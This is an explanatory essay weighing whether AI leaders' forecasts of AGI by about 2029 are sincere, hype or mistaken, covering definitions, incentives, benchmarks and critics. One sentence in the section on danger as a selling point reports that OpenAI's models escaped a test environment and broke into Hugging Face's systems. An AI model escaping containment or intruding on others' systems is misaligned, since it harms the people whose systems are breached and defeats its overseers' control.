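# Are forecasts of AGI by 2029 credible, or are they marketing?

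## The forecasts and the charge of hype

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work. Today's best-known systems, ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, run on large language models, which their makers train on huge amounts of text and then train further to answer, reason and act. These models beat most people at some tasks, including hard mathematics, but still make mistakes on others that people find easy. An AGI would have few such gaps. The term began in technical papers, and its meaning has since shifted, as Musser observes in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*. The charter of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* notes that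 this definition requires both breadth across kinds of work and enough independence to work without a person directing each step. Other companies use other definitions, and there is no agreed test for whether a system qualifies.

The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind expect AGI, or something close to it, by about 2029. Some of their colleagues think it has already arrived. All three companies sell AI, and many critics call the forecasts hype, meaning claims that go beyond the evidence and that people make or spread because they attract money or attention. Other critics think the forecasters are sincere but wrong.

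### Where the date comes from

The 2029 date comes from Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor and futurist. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), he argued that computing power would keep growing exponentially and that machines would reach human-level intelligence by 2029. Three years later he publicly bet the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor $10,000 that a computer would pass the Turing test by that year. In a Turing test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a hidden person and a hidden machine and tries to tell which is which. The test covers only conversation, which is much narrower than what AI companies now mean by AGI, so a forecast of AGI by 2029 is a broader claim than the one Kurzweil bet on.

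Kurzweil's book also directly influenced Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind in 2010 and is now its chief AGI scientist. Legg read it in 2001 and, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家, took from it the ideas that computing power would grow exponentially for at least some decades and that the world's stock of data would too. He published his own estimate in 2009, centred on about 2028, and repeated it on his blog at the end of 2011. Because Legg had borrowed Kurzweil's main premises, the closeness of 2028 to Kurzweil's 2029 is weak evidence that the two reached their dates independently. But Legg first published his estimate before DeepMind existed, which is evidence against the idea that someone invented the date to sell products.

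### What the company leaders say now

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, told *The Wall Street Journal Magazine* in October 2026 that AGI was two to three years away, which means 2028 or 2029. "It's soon," he said. "I'm updating nearer and nearer." Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026) gives his earlier estimates as five to ten years in December 2025 and around 2030, possibly sooner, in May 2026. The Free Press Journal (2026) notes that outlets disagree about some of the earlier figures, so it is uncertain how quickly his forecast has moved. Hassabis sets a high bar for AGI, requiring the full range of human cognitive abilities. He has proposed an "Einstein Test", which very few humans would pass, to see whether a system trained only on what people knew up to 1911 could derive general relativity, as Einstein did by 1915.

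Legg uses a lower threshold for AGI. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*, which reports an interview from December 2025, he defines "minimal AGI" as an artificial agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do. "Full AGI" covers everything human minds have managed, including new scientific theories and symphonies, and Legg expected it three to six years after minimal AGI. In September 2026 he was still "comfortable" with a 50% chance of minimal AGI by 2028 and thought it premature to say that anyone had achieved AGI, according to CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports*. He revised his forecast on 25 November, according to VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026). Inc. Russia reports that he raised it from 50%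 to 65% and connects the change with a burst of AI results in mathematics and physics that month.

Hassabis and Legg work for the same company and both name 2028, but their forecasts differ because Legg's date is for a milestone short of full AGI, while Hassabis describes something close to what Legg calls full AGI. Based on the gap Legg gave between the two in December 2025, full AGI would come no earlier than about 2030, though he may well have shortened that gap too.

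OpenAI's discussion of AGI has shifted from when it will arrive to whether it already has. Earlier in 2026, the company's president, Greg Brockman, described himself as "70 to 80% there" and expected AGI within a couple of years, though it would still be "jagged", meaning excellent at some tasks and poor at others (R&D World). OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. Brockman told reporters that he personally believed the company had reached AGI, left users to judge for themselves, and closed the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era" (Fried 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). The launch materials did not claim that OpenAI had reached AGI. At the same briefing, Brockman called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to an account quoted in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler 2026).

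The position of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, is less clear. ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) reports that he said in July 2026 that the singularity had arrived. The word usually means the point at which technical progress becomes too fast for people to foresee. In August he told *TIME* that OpenAI would have a system he would consider AGI before the end of 2026. His head of research, Mark Chen, said the company was about 80% of the way there, but Infobae's *Qué es la inteligencia artificial general* (2026) points out that no scale exists for such a figure. Days before Astra's release, Altman told a podcast that AGI was "a very poorly defined term" and that he had been about to call it "an irrelevant marketing term", according to Formosa Deportiva's *OpenAI hails new era of artificial general intelligence with Astra model release*. In his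 most recent public prediction, on 1 December, he said OpenAI's next class of models would be the smartest thing humanity knows of. Business Standard's report on that appearance, *AI progress 'astonishing', driving 'new renaissance'* (2026), gives no date for AGI.

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the maker of Claude, prefers the term "powerful AI". He describes it as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", which Quartz explains as millions of AI systems, smarter than Nobel laureates, working together at machine speed. That is well beyond minimal AGI. At Davos in January 2025, he predicted AI better than almost all humans at almost all tasks in two to three years. In June 2026, he wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that powerful AI was likely if scaling, the improvement that comes from using more computing power and data, held up for another year or two. The wording differs, but both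 forecasts point to 2027 or the first half of 2028, so his date moved by perhaps half a year in eighteen months.

Taken together, 2029 is the late edge of what these five expect.

### Medians, modes and bare dates

A date can mean several things in a forecast. A median forecast is the date by which the forecaster thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened. A modal forecast is the single date the forecaster thinks most likely. For AGI the two can lie years apart, because there is a limit to how soon it could arrive and none to how late. Here is an invented forecast that shows the effect:

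| Year | Chance that AGI arrives in that year | Chance that it has arrived by the end of that year |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 15% | 15% |
| 2028 | 13% | 28% |
| 2029 | 10% | 38% |
| 2030 | 8% | 46% |
| 2031 | 6% | 52% |
| Later or never | 48% | – |

The mode is 2027 and the median is 2031. A newspaper could truthfully report 2027 as this forecaster's most likely year for AGI, even though the forecaster thinks AGI probably won't arrive by the end of 2029.

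Legg's original forecast had this shape. In his 2009 chart, as Aigazine describes it, the most likely date fell in the mid-2020s, while the expected value, the average of all possible dates weighted by their probability, was near 2028. Fortune (2025) calls 2028 his median. The gap between the most likely date and the median matters for independent forecasters too. In November 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now forecasts AI progress, adopted a baseline scenario in which AI begins to improve itself explosively in 2027. A baseline scenario is a single story chosen as the main one, so its date is closer to a mode than to a median. Zvi Mowshowitz reports the change in *AI #194* and warns readers against treating such predictions as assurances. Even for a well-calibrated forecaster, whose stated probabilities match how often things happen, half of all events will arrive after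 the median date. If explosive self-improvement doesn't begin in 2027, Kokotajlo should lose some credibility, but not all of it.

A forecast is less informative when it gives a date without a probability. Hassabis gave no probability for "two to three years", and Altman gave none for "before the end of 2026", so each might be a median, a mode or a target for the staff. Amodei attached a condition to his forecast. Of the five, only Legg has given a probability, and his 65% leaves about one chance in three that 2028 ends without even minimal AGI.

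The headlines also missed that Legg had already become more optimistic while he was still forecasting 50%. Suppose his 2009 curve gave AGI a 35% chance of arriving by autumn 2026 and a 50% chance by the end of 2028. AGI had not arrived by September 2026, so only 65 points of probability remained, 15 of them before the end of 2028. The same curve would then have given a 23% chance of AGI by the end of 2028. (The 35% is a guess, but any curve that peaks in the mid-2020s gives a similar result.) Legg still said 50% that month, so he must have found the progress since 2009 much more encouraging than his original forecast required. His increase to 65% in November continued that revision.

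### Four claims inside one word

People who call these forecasts hype may mean that "AGI" is undefined, that the speaker does not believe the forecast, that the speaker profits from it, or that it is false. Critics and the people answering them often conflate these claims, but any one can be true without the others, and evidence for one is mostly useless for assessing the rest.

OpenAI's own leaders support the complaint about definition. Tech Trenches' *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era* lists three tests of AGI at the company: economically valuable work in the charter, a threshold of $100 billion in profit in a reported contract with Microsoft, and Brockman's personal judgment at the launch. Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia has said that AGI already exists because an AI agent could create a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars, yet he put the odds of 100,000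 such agents building Nvidia at zero. A forecast cannot come true or fail if the speaker will not say what would count as AGI, so it is a mistake to call it false. But this fault is limited to particular statements. Legg's standard of "cognitive tasks most people typically do" is somewhat imprecise, though one can still imagine checking it.

Claiming that a speaker does not believe their own forecast accuses them of dishonesty, which outsiders can rarely prove. The useful evidence would be what the person says in private, or does when acting on the belief requires a sacrifice. Hassabis has acknowledged that he meant some of his urgent language to make governments, economists and the public take AGI more seriously, but he did not say that he doubted the date. In September 2026, Amodei (2026) called on the industry in *We Must Pace the Frontier* to improve its models more slowly, and complained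 that Anthropic's warnings get it accused of hype. One would expect someone who believed the forecasts to call for slowing down their own product. Such a call would also suit a company that wants customers and regulators to see it as the responsible one, and Quartz read an earlier essay of his partly as such positioning.

Profit is the easiest of the four to establish. All five leaders gain if investors and customers think AGI is near. Altman made his December prediction on stage with the head of Amazon Web Services, at an event where the two companies announced an expanded partnership. A listener with no other evidence should discount a claim made in that setting. It is harder to say by how much, because people who sincerely expected AGI would also have been the most likely to start companies to build it.

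The charge that the forecasts are false is the only one about AI itself. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the field, makes it when he calls large language models "deeply flawed imitators" and says that a trillion-dollar bet rests on a confusion about them. Someone can agree with him and still believe that every AI executive is sincere. If a forecast is stated as a probability, the charge is that the probability is too high, and a single outcome will not settle that.

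Whether a speaker stands to gain from a claim is a poor guide to whether it is true. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed, which he had worked out with Claude over about six weeks. Anthropic sells Claude and had every reason to want people to believe the news, but the news was true. The proof was about 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check each logical step. The organisations that maintain Lean and its mathematical library confirmed it the next day, after Andrew Sutherland of MIT and others had run their own checks, according to VentureBeat. Ernest Rutherford had no product to protect in 1933 when he dismissed the idea of getting useful power from the atom as "moonshine", and he knew more about the atomic nucleus than almost anyone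 alive, but the first nuclear reactor ran in Chicago nine years later.

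## The case that AGI forecasts are marketing

Critics can call an AGI forecast marketing without claiming that an executive invented the date. Much of their argument concerns the effects of such forecasts, and it starts with the term "AGI".

### A label without a product

In *The Myth of AGI* (2025), sociologist Alex Hanna and linguist Emily Bender argue that "AGI" does not refer to any particular technology that is about to arrive. They call the term "a vague signifier" for something that will somehow bring endless abundance, and they say people define it in whatever way suits their business. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg has said he has no "one-sentence, pithy definition" of it. Ilya Sutskever led chants of "Feel the AGI!" around the office when he was OpenAI's chief scientist. Hanna and Bender think the point of the word is to inspire awe, as "AI" did before marketers overused it.

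AGI is so loosely defined that people can use it to promise almost anything. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, has said that people need not worry about AI's carbon emissions because AGI will solve climate change. Nobody can hold a company to that, since no company has said which product would do it. Speakers can also replace AGI with a bigger goal. In January 2025 Masayoshi Son, who runs the investment company SoftBank, helped announce Stargate, a programme to build data centres for OpenAI. He told the audience that AGI was coming "very, very soon", then said that the goal was not AGI but superintelligence, which usually means AI far better than the best people at virtually every intellectual task.

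John McCarthy and three colleagues coined "artificial intelligence" in a 1955 grant proposal for a summer project at Dartmouth College. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, says that it was a marketing term even then, because they needed a name that would cover a set of unrelated problems, appeal to a funder and sound different from the rival field of cybernetics. The same term now covers protein-structure prediction, chess programs, face matching and chatbots. Bender regards this grouping as part of the marketing, because it suggests that a single technology can do all of these things.

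Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus give a different history in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*. They say that AGI once had a fairly stable scientific meaning, which was robust, flexible competence across a wide range of environments, including unfamiliar ones. They trace this meaning partly to a formal definition of intelligence that Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter published in 2007. They argue that in recent years some people have weakened the term by equating it with high scores on benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks for comparing models) or with a share of economically useful work. They note that this happened alongside "growing commercial and strategic incentives", but the timing does not establish a motive.

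The disagreement matters because if the term had a meaning that people later loosened, readers can hold forecasters to the older standard. The dates support Quattrociocchi and his co-authors, at least for Legg, who published his definition three years before he co-founded DeepMind.

Progress can be real even when the label for it is vague. Hanna and Bender described chatbots such as ChatGPT as programs proficient at one thing, predicting words from other words. Large language models do learn in large part by predicting text, but the description was a poor guide to what they would soon do. Fifteen months later, OpenAI showed GPT-6 Astra formatting a legal contract and building a 3D game while it booked a tennis court, Fried reported. The model had also helped improve a mathematical result on the gaps between prime numbers. Siegler calls AGI a marketing term and the progress amazing in the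 same article, and the two claims are compatible.

### Why near dates help to raise money

AI companies have to pay for chips, buildings and electricity long before they know what the resulting models will earn. *Startups and academics clash* (Barfield, 2025), an article for the news agency AFP, reports that forecasts of AGI within a few years help to justify that spending. Kristian Kersting, an AI researcher at the Technical University of Darmstadt, told AFP that businesses had "made these big investments, and they have to pay off".

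The sooner investors expect AGI to arrive, the more it is worth to them today. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose they want a return of 15% a year from something this risky, and AGI would be worth $1 trillion to them on the day it arrives. That prospect is worth about $660 billion today if AGI is three years away, but only about $61 billion if it is twenty years away. Persuading investors that AGI will come in 2029 rather than 2046 therefore makes it about eleven times as valuable to them now.

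Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who directs the AI: Futures and Responsibility programme at Cambridge, gave Barfield a more innocent explanation for the gap between company leaders and academics. People who are very optimistic about present techniques are more likely to join a company that is putting large resources into them. On this view, their optimism comes before their financial interest. Legg fits this pattern, since he published his estimate before he had a company to promote.

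Self-selection is a good answer to the charge of dishonesty, but it doesn't make the forecasts more accurate. If optimists are more likely to join AI companies, the people who run those companies are more optimistic than the wider field, and their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Investors could also select for optimism, since a founder who sincerely expected AGI in 2060 would struggle to raise billions of dollars today. The industry's forecasts could therefore skew early without anyone lying. Comparing the forecasts of people with and without a stake can help separate these explanations.

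### Danger as a selling point

Kersting thinks company leaders' repeated warnings that AGI could be catastrophic are part of the pitch, though they may seem an odd way to sell something. He parodied them for Barfield: "this is so dangerous that only I can operate it". The imagined executive then offers to sacrifice himself for everyone else, who end up dependent on him. Leaders who give such warnings present their product to customers as powerful, and themselves to governments as the responsible owners it needs.

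Amodei's writing is the usual example. Fortune (2026) described his long January 2026 essay on AI's dangers as partly "a novella-length marketing message", though it did not accuse him of insincerity. Anthropic has found that its focus on safety helps it win large corporate customers, because work meant to prevent catastrophes also makes its models more reliable and easier to control. Gary Marcus is harsher, writing in *Hype, Anthropic's Dario Amodei, the podcasters who love him* that Amodei has learned to get press by saying outrageous things and that podcasters repeat his dates as fact.

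Altman does something similar. On 2 September 2026, the day before OpenAI released Astra, he told Axios (2026) that the company had "much, much, much more capable models coming soon" and that the next generation would be "sobering for everybody". In expressing worry, he also told any customers reading that OpenAI's next product would be a big improvement.

Yet Altman doubts that fear has been good for the industry. In August 2026 he complained on a podcast that AI builders had spent years discussing extinction and lost jobs without explaining the benefits, according to Free Press Journal's *Sam Altman Says AI Industry Has Failed To Explain Its Benefits*. Many people took this as a dig at Anthropic, so it was hardly neutral. Fear may also impress investors and corporate buyers while putting off the public.

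In July, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The company then delayed Astra to add safeguards, and at launch it withheld the most advanced hacking abilities from ordinary customers. If OpenAI had wanted only the publicity that comes from warning about danger, it could have issued the warning and released Astra on time.

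Marcus extends the complaint to people with nothing to sell. In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, he argued in March 2026 that "doomers", people who expect AI to cause a catastrophe, had sped up its development, even though many of them want to slow it. By insisting that language models were about to change the world, they gave the companies "essentially free publicity", which was more persuasive because they were nominally independent. In his account, the companies grew rich on a promise they had yet to keep, and officials in Washington came to see the technology as critical to the nation. Marcus suspects that this is partly why Pete Hegseth, who ran the Pentagon, reacted so aggressively when Amodei refused to let it use Claude for mass surveillance and autonomous drones. A commenter on the essay used the established term "criti-hype", which means criticism that accepts the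 seller's claims about a technology and turns them into warnings.

This argument is about effects, and Marcus grants that most of the doomers meant well. It also depends on the doomers being wrong. If AGI is close, people needed to hear about it, even if the news helped OpenAI raise money. Some of Marcus's reasons for thinking AGI is distant no longer hold. In a draft from the summer of 2025, quoted in his essay, he was "hard-pressed to find any domain" in which language models truly act without human intervention. By September 2026, OpenAI had classed Astra as able to find unknown security flaws and exploit well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance. Ó hÉigeartaigh advised Barfield that even if AGI comes much later than the companies say, it would matter so much that governments should plan for it, as they would for another pandemic.

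### The launch of GPT-6 Astra

Most of these complaints came up within a single week in September 2026. On 3 September, Brockman welcomed reporters to "the AGI era" and tied the claim mainly to Astra's ability to operate a computer as a person would. In *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*, Forlini (2026) reports that he called it "not unreasonable" to feel that the era had begun, and said AGI had come gradually rather than in the one big moment he once predicted. A few days later he wrote that the era was beginning and left readers to date it from "this model, the last one, or the next one", as Business Today reported. His statements closely match Hanna and Bender's description of AGI as a label that stretches to fit the product line.

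Some critics think the timing is significant. Under its earlier deal with Microsoft, OpenAI would have stopped sharing revenue once it was judged to have reached AGI. On 27 April the companies amended the deal so that the payments run through 2030 regardless of how the technology progresses. Brockman said at the launch that reaching AGI no longer had any contractual effect. Tech Trenches, a newsletter by a software engineer, points out that the amendment and the launch were 129 days apart, but concedes that the order of events doesn't prove a motive.

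The amendment is evidence both for and against a financial motive. OpenAI gave up a direct reward for reaching AGI before its president announced it, which makes a simple attempt to profit from the announcement less likely. But Microsoft lost its main reason to dispute such an announcement, so OpenAI could make one much more easily. ThePrint reports that OpenAI's agreement with Amazon also includes an AGI threshold. If it does, announcing AGI may still have affected OpenAI's finances.

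OpenAI's choice of evidence is easier to criticise. Its launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives a score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of reasoning in unfamiliar situations, but Astra reached that score with an enhanced harness (the set of tools around the model). With the standard harness it scored 66%, and Forlini's article needed a clarification the next day to explain the difference. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, said it was not claiming that Astra was AGI. The launch materials also left out GDPval, OpenAI's own test of economically valuable tasks in 44 occupations. Tech Trenches points out that, of OpenAI's measures, GDPval is the closest to the definition of AGI in the company's charter, though even a high score would not have proved the claim.

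The progress was still large, even without special tools. The score on the standard harness was 66%, compared with 7.8% for OpenAI's previous best model and 30% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. On AutomationBench, another benchmark OpenAI published, the score rose from 13.3 to 41.4. Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, accepted that Astra might have remarkable new abilities, but objected in Information Age that the hype "moves far too quickly" from results on particular tests to claims about an era.

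Jensen Huang of Nvidia went further than Brockman. On Sunday 6 September he wrote on X that "AGI has arrived". He added that OpenAI had trained Astra on 100,000 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips (an earlier version of the post, which he deleted, said 300,000, according to Fortune (2026)) and that 400,000 more were on the way. Believing that these chips had produced AGI would give customers a strong reason to want more of them. UNIAN's *Глава Nvidia заявив, що людство увійшло в епоху AGI* reports that Nvidia had just announced quarterly revenue of $96 billion, including $89 billion from data centres.

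It was also his second such announcement of the year, after his claim about the billion-dollar app to the podcaster Lex Fridman in March. TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* reports that he dismissed the milestone as senseless on an earnings call in August. In September he gave no definition of AGI that would explain how it could arrive six months after he said it had been achieved.

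Marcus replied within hours. "Huang gave no evidence and no definitions," he said, and he described the post as an attempted "takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat". He said Astra still fell short by conventional definitions, and he shared his own ten-point list, which it mostly failed. He was right about the missing definition, and the consultancy Forrester agreed with him. But Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* also accused Marcus of moving the goalposts, because several of his requirements look more like superintelligence, and it concluded that a weak form of AGI had arrived. Huang's post was poor evidence for his claim, but that does not make the claim false.

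Not everyone with a stake in Astra claimed that AGI had arrived. On the day of Huang's post, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for extreme caution and voluntary slowdowns, as The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) reported. Legg said the same month that it was premature to claim AGI, though he works for a competitor that does not want OpenAI to get there first. Huang and Brockman were also making claims about the present. Their loose claims are a reason to distrust the next announcement that AGI is here, but they are weak evidence about whether a more careful forecaster is right about 2028 or 2029.

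### What the executives think of the word

Some company leaders agree with critics about the term, though Altman has gone back and forth. In January 2025 he told Bloomberg that AGI had "become a very sloppy term", as PYMNTS's *Sam Altman* reports, but the next month he wrote that systems which "start to point to AGI" were coming into view. In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5, which disappointed many who had expected a breakthrough, and he told CNBC that AGI was "not a super useful term". A year later he gave *TIME* his forecast of AGI before the end of 2026.

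In a podcast on 1 September 2026, Altman called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term". Asked how significant a declaration of AGI would be, he said it would have no significance, though he still thought AGI was "close, at least". Two days later, OpenAI's president made something very like that declaration. Toby Walsh, chief scientist at the University of New South Wales's AI institute, agreed with Altman's description but told Information Age that the term was "not so meaningless to OpenAI", which needs to achieve AGI to keep raising money. Investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion in March, and it is preparing to sell shares to the public.

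Anthropic's leaders have been more consistent. Windows Central's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei claims AI could surpass "almost all humans at almost everything"* reports that Amodei dismissed AGI as a "marketing term" in an interview with *The Wall Street Journal* at Davos in January 2025. Tech Newsday's *The AGI concept is already outdated, Anthropic co-founder says* (2026) reports that his sister Daniela, the company's president, told CNBC a year later that AGI had once been a useful concept but that AI had already passed it by some definitions. She gave coding as the clearest example.

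These remarks support much of what Hanna and Bender say about the word. They weaken the forecasts less, because the speakers dropped the term but kept the prediction. A sceptic can reply that Amodei merely swapped one slogan for another. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, treats his phrase "geniuses in a data center" as sublime imagery that serves the same purpose. But Amodei had also given a description and a deadline. He made his Davos forecast in the same interview in which he dismissed the term AGI, and anyone can check in January 2028 whether it has come true.

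## The case that the forecasts are sincere but wrong

Many of the researchers who doubt the 2029 date make no claim about anyone's motives. They argue that large language models lack abilities that a human-level system would need, and that scaling will not supply them. They say the models stop learning after release, lose track during long tasks, understand little of the physical world and make mistakes that a child would avoid. Progress in 2026 has weakened some of these objections much more than others.

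### Learning stops when training ends

A language model stores what it has learned in billions of numbers called weights. Training changes the weights a little at a time to improve the model's output. The company then freezes the weights and releases the model, and nothing a user tells it afterwards changes them. The model can still use the text it is given, including the earlier part of a conversation, but it loses what it learned from that text once the text is gone.

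Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026) write in *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it* that deployed models learn "essentially nothing", whereas children learn and act from birth. Engineers instead have to collect new data and build a new model. A larger training set doesn't solve the problem, because the world keeps changing and producing rare cases that no training set contained. A new employee spends months learning a firm's customers, software and unwritten rules, but a model that doesn't learn after deployment starts every job without that knowledge.

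Companies can't simply let the weights keep changing. Researchers showed in 1989 that when a neural network learns one thing after another, the later lessons can overwrite the earlier ones. Most AI agents, which are models equipped with tools for acting on a computer, keep notes instead. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a benchmark that more than 50 professionals helped to write, covers both options in one formula:

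(θₙ₊₁, sₙ₊₁) = U(θₙ, sₙ, eₙ)

Here θ stands for the weights, s for everything the agent keeps outside them, such as notes and saved procedures, and e for its latest experience. U is the process that turns experience into changes. When the weights are frozen, all the learning has to go into s.

Notes can help a lot. *Learning on the Job* (2026) gave frozen models an external memory built from verdicts on their past work and from later corrections. With this memory, Mistral Large succeeded on the first try 2.6 times as often as it did with a fixed set of reference documents. The method also solved 22 of 84 previously unsolved tasks. One model's notes also helped another, so a company could give all its agents the experience of one, which it can't do with employees.

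*Continual Learning Exam* is a harder test, with 120 jobs from 89 professional roles and five assignments per job. An agent has to pass each assignment to unlock the next, and later assignments build on what it should have learned earlier. The best system, Anthropic's Claude Code running the Opus 5 model, passed 47.7% of the assignments and finished 23.3% of the jobs, even though it received feedback and a second try whenever it failed. Across 17 combinations of model and software, the second try typically added only 5.3 percentage points.

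The headline score makes Opus 5 look weaker than it was. Its percentages correspond to 286 assignments passed and 28 jobs finished. Each of the other 92 jobs ended at one failed assignment, so Opus 5 attempted 378 assignments and passed 76% of them. If its chance of passing had been 76% on every assignment, it would have finished about 25% of the jobs, slightly more than it did. The totals therefore provide no evidence that experience helped with later assignments, though those assignments may have been harder. Newer models may also do better, as GPT-6 Astra did on ARC-AGI-3.

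The objection still holds, but "essentially nothing" overstates it. In an April 2026 interview with Hassabis, Garry Tan, who runs the startup investor Y Combinator, described current agent memory as a kind of stopgap. Hassabis agreed, according to OKKY's Korean transcript, *딥마인드 Demis Hassabis가 말하는 Agent, Memory, 과학의 미래*. He had written his doctorate on how the brain fits new knowledge into what it already knows, and he pointed out that the brain replays important experiences during sleep. An agent that keeps notes does only part of what the brain does with new knowledge.

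### Small errors add up over long work

A model can process only a limited amount of text at once. Companies have greatly raised this limit, but Tom's Guide notes that assistants still lose important information or fail to connect details over long conversations and tasks.

Small errors also compound over long tasks. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish a 100-step job correctly only 37% of the time if any mistake ruins the job. A system that seems nearly perfect in a short demonstration can therefore be useless for a week's work. But if the model improves from 99% to 99.9% on each step, its success rate on the whole job rises to 90%. This supports the forecasters, because a modest gain in reliability can make routine work of a task that looked far out of reach. Present failures on long work are thus a poor guide to what models will be able to do in three years.

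An agent can repair the mistakes it notices, and mathematics makes mistakes unusually easy to notice. Claude and Levent Alpöge worked on their proof of the Riemann hypothesis from 6 October to 16 November, according to a timeline that Alpöge says Claude compiled. Lean rejects any invalid step, so an error could delay them but could not go unnoticed in the final proof. A system that always lost track of what it was doing during long tasks could not have produced such a proof.

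Most jobs have no equivalent of Lean. Nobody can run a program to find out whether a merger is wise or whether a report has left out the fact its reader most needed. The professional assignments in *Continual Learning Exam* are closer to ordinary work, because the agent learns what was wrong only after it hands something in. This difference in feedback probably explains much of the contrast between the low completion rates there and the success of the Riemann proof.

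### What a four-year-old has seen

Yann LeCun's objection would still apply if the models kept better notes and made fewer mistakes. LeCun developed the convolutional neural network, a design that computers still use to interpret images, and spent 12 years as Meta's chief AI scientist. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that he considers language models useful but doesn't think they will lead to real intelligence. He wants to build "world models", which learn how the physical world behaves, as a child or an animal does.

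His best-known argument compares the data that language models and children take in. According to Kiến Thức's *Bố già AI” bác bỏ khả năng AI thông minh ngang con người*, a typical large language model trains on about 20 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), or 60 terabytes at three bytes each. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and takes in roughly two megabytes a second through the eyes, or around 100 terabytes in total. By this count, a small child has received more data from sight alone than a leading model has from most of the text on the internet.

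The comparison shows little more than that text is not the only large source of data. Most of what a child sees in one second is almost identical to what the child saw the second before, while text is less repetitive. People born blind receive almost none of those 100 terabytes and still learn to reason. Many developers also already train models on images and video.

LeCun has a better argument in the paper with Dupoux and Malik, which distinguishes learning by observation from learning by action. A system that only observes will struggle to tell causes from coincidences. It may learn that a barometer falls before a storm, for instance, but not whether pushing the needle down would bring rain. A child who can reach the barometer can find out. Language models at first learned only from text. Agents can now test causes inside a computer by running code and checking the results, but they have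 far less opportunity to do so in a kitchen or a laboratory.

How much this matters for the 2029 date depends on how the forecaster defines AGI. Someone who defines it as the ability to do intellectual work at a computer can still predict AGI by 2029 while accepting that no robot will be able to clean an unfamiliar house by then. Hassabis has a harder case to make, because his broader definition would include judging how objects will move and what will happen if they are dropped.

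LeCun now has money at stake too. He left Meta to start a company, AMI, which has reportedly raised $1 billion to build world models. If a financial interest is a reason to discount Altman's optimism about language models, it is also a reason to discount LeCun's pessimism about them.

### Elementary mistakes

Gary Marcus emphasizes language models' errors more than their missing senses. In a lecture at the Royal Society in October 2025, he said that the models "do stupid things all the time". He said they could not label the parts of an elephant, drew five hands when he wanted three, and produced wiring diagrams that could kill anyone who followed them. He thinks these errors share a cause, which he first described in 1998: neural networks do well on cases that resemble their training data and often fail on cases that don't. More data widens the range of cases they can handle but doesn't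 remove the weakness. He also argues that scaling is only an observed trend, like the steady shrinking of computer chips, and that such trends end.

Brockman conceded that AI has weak spots when he called it "jagged", as R&D World reported, but he and Marcus disagree about whether those weak spots have a common cause that scaling can't fix.

One way to test Marcus's explanation is to give models unfamiliar puzzles. In early 2025 the best models solved only about 4% of ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles that people find easy and that are meant to be unlike anything in the training data. Some sceptics took scores like this as a reason to expect no AGI by 2030. Then Astra scored 66% on the next version, ARC-AGI-3. A system that broke down whenever a problem was unfamiliar could not have done that. Marcus can still say that it fails too often, but it has become hard to defend the claim that scaling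 and further training don't reduce the weakness.

AI systems still have strange weaknesses. In late November 2026, Zvi Mowshowitz called them "remarkably bad" at writing. He quoted the journalist Kelsey Piper, who had given models the lead-up to a scene in an obscure detective novel. They wrote better when she asked them to predict the next passage than when she asked them to write it. The models evidently had the ability, but asking for it directly didn't bring it out.

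Marcus drew up his ten-point list for a bet with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher, and meant it to describe an AI as good as the best people. In the summer of 2026, before Astra and that autumn's mathematical results, he wrote in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity* that current systems could manage at most two of the ten and that superintelligence would probably not arrive this decade. Even if he is right, AI could match ordinary people at most intellectual work well before it matches the best people at everything.

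### How many researchers agreed

Critics of near-term AGI forecasts often cite a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society. In its report on the future of AI research, AAAI (2025) found that 76% of respondents thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield AGI. The question covered all current approaches, though people often describe the result as being about language models alone. The question was also about a method rather than a date, so a respondent could answer "very unlikely" and still expect a new idea to produce AGI by 2029.

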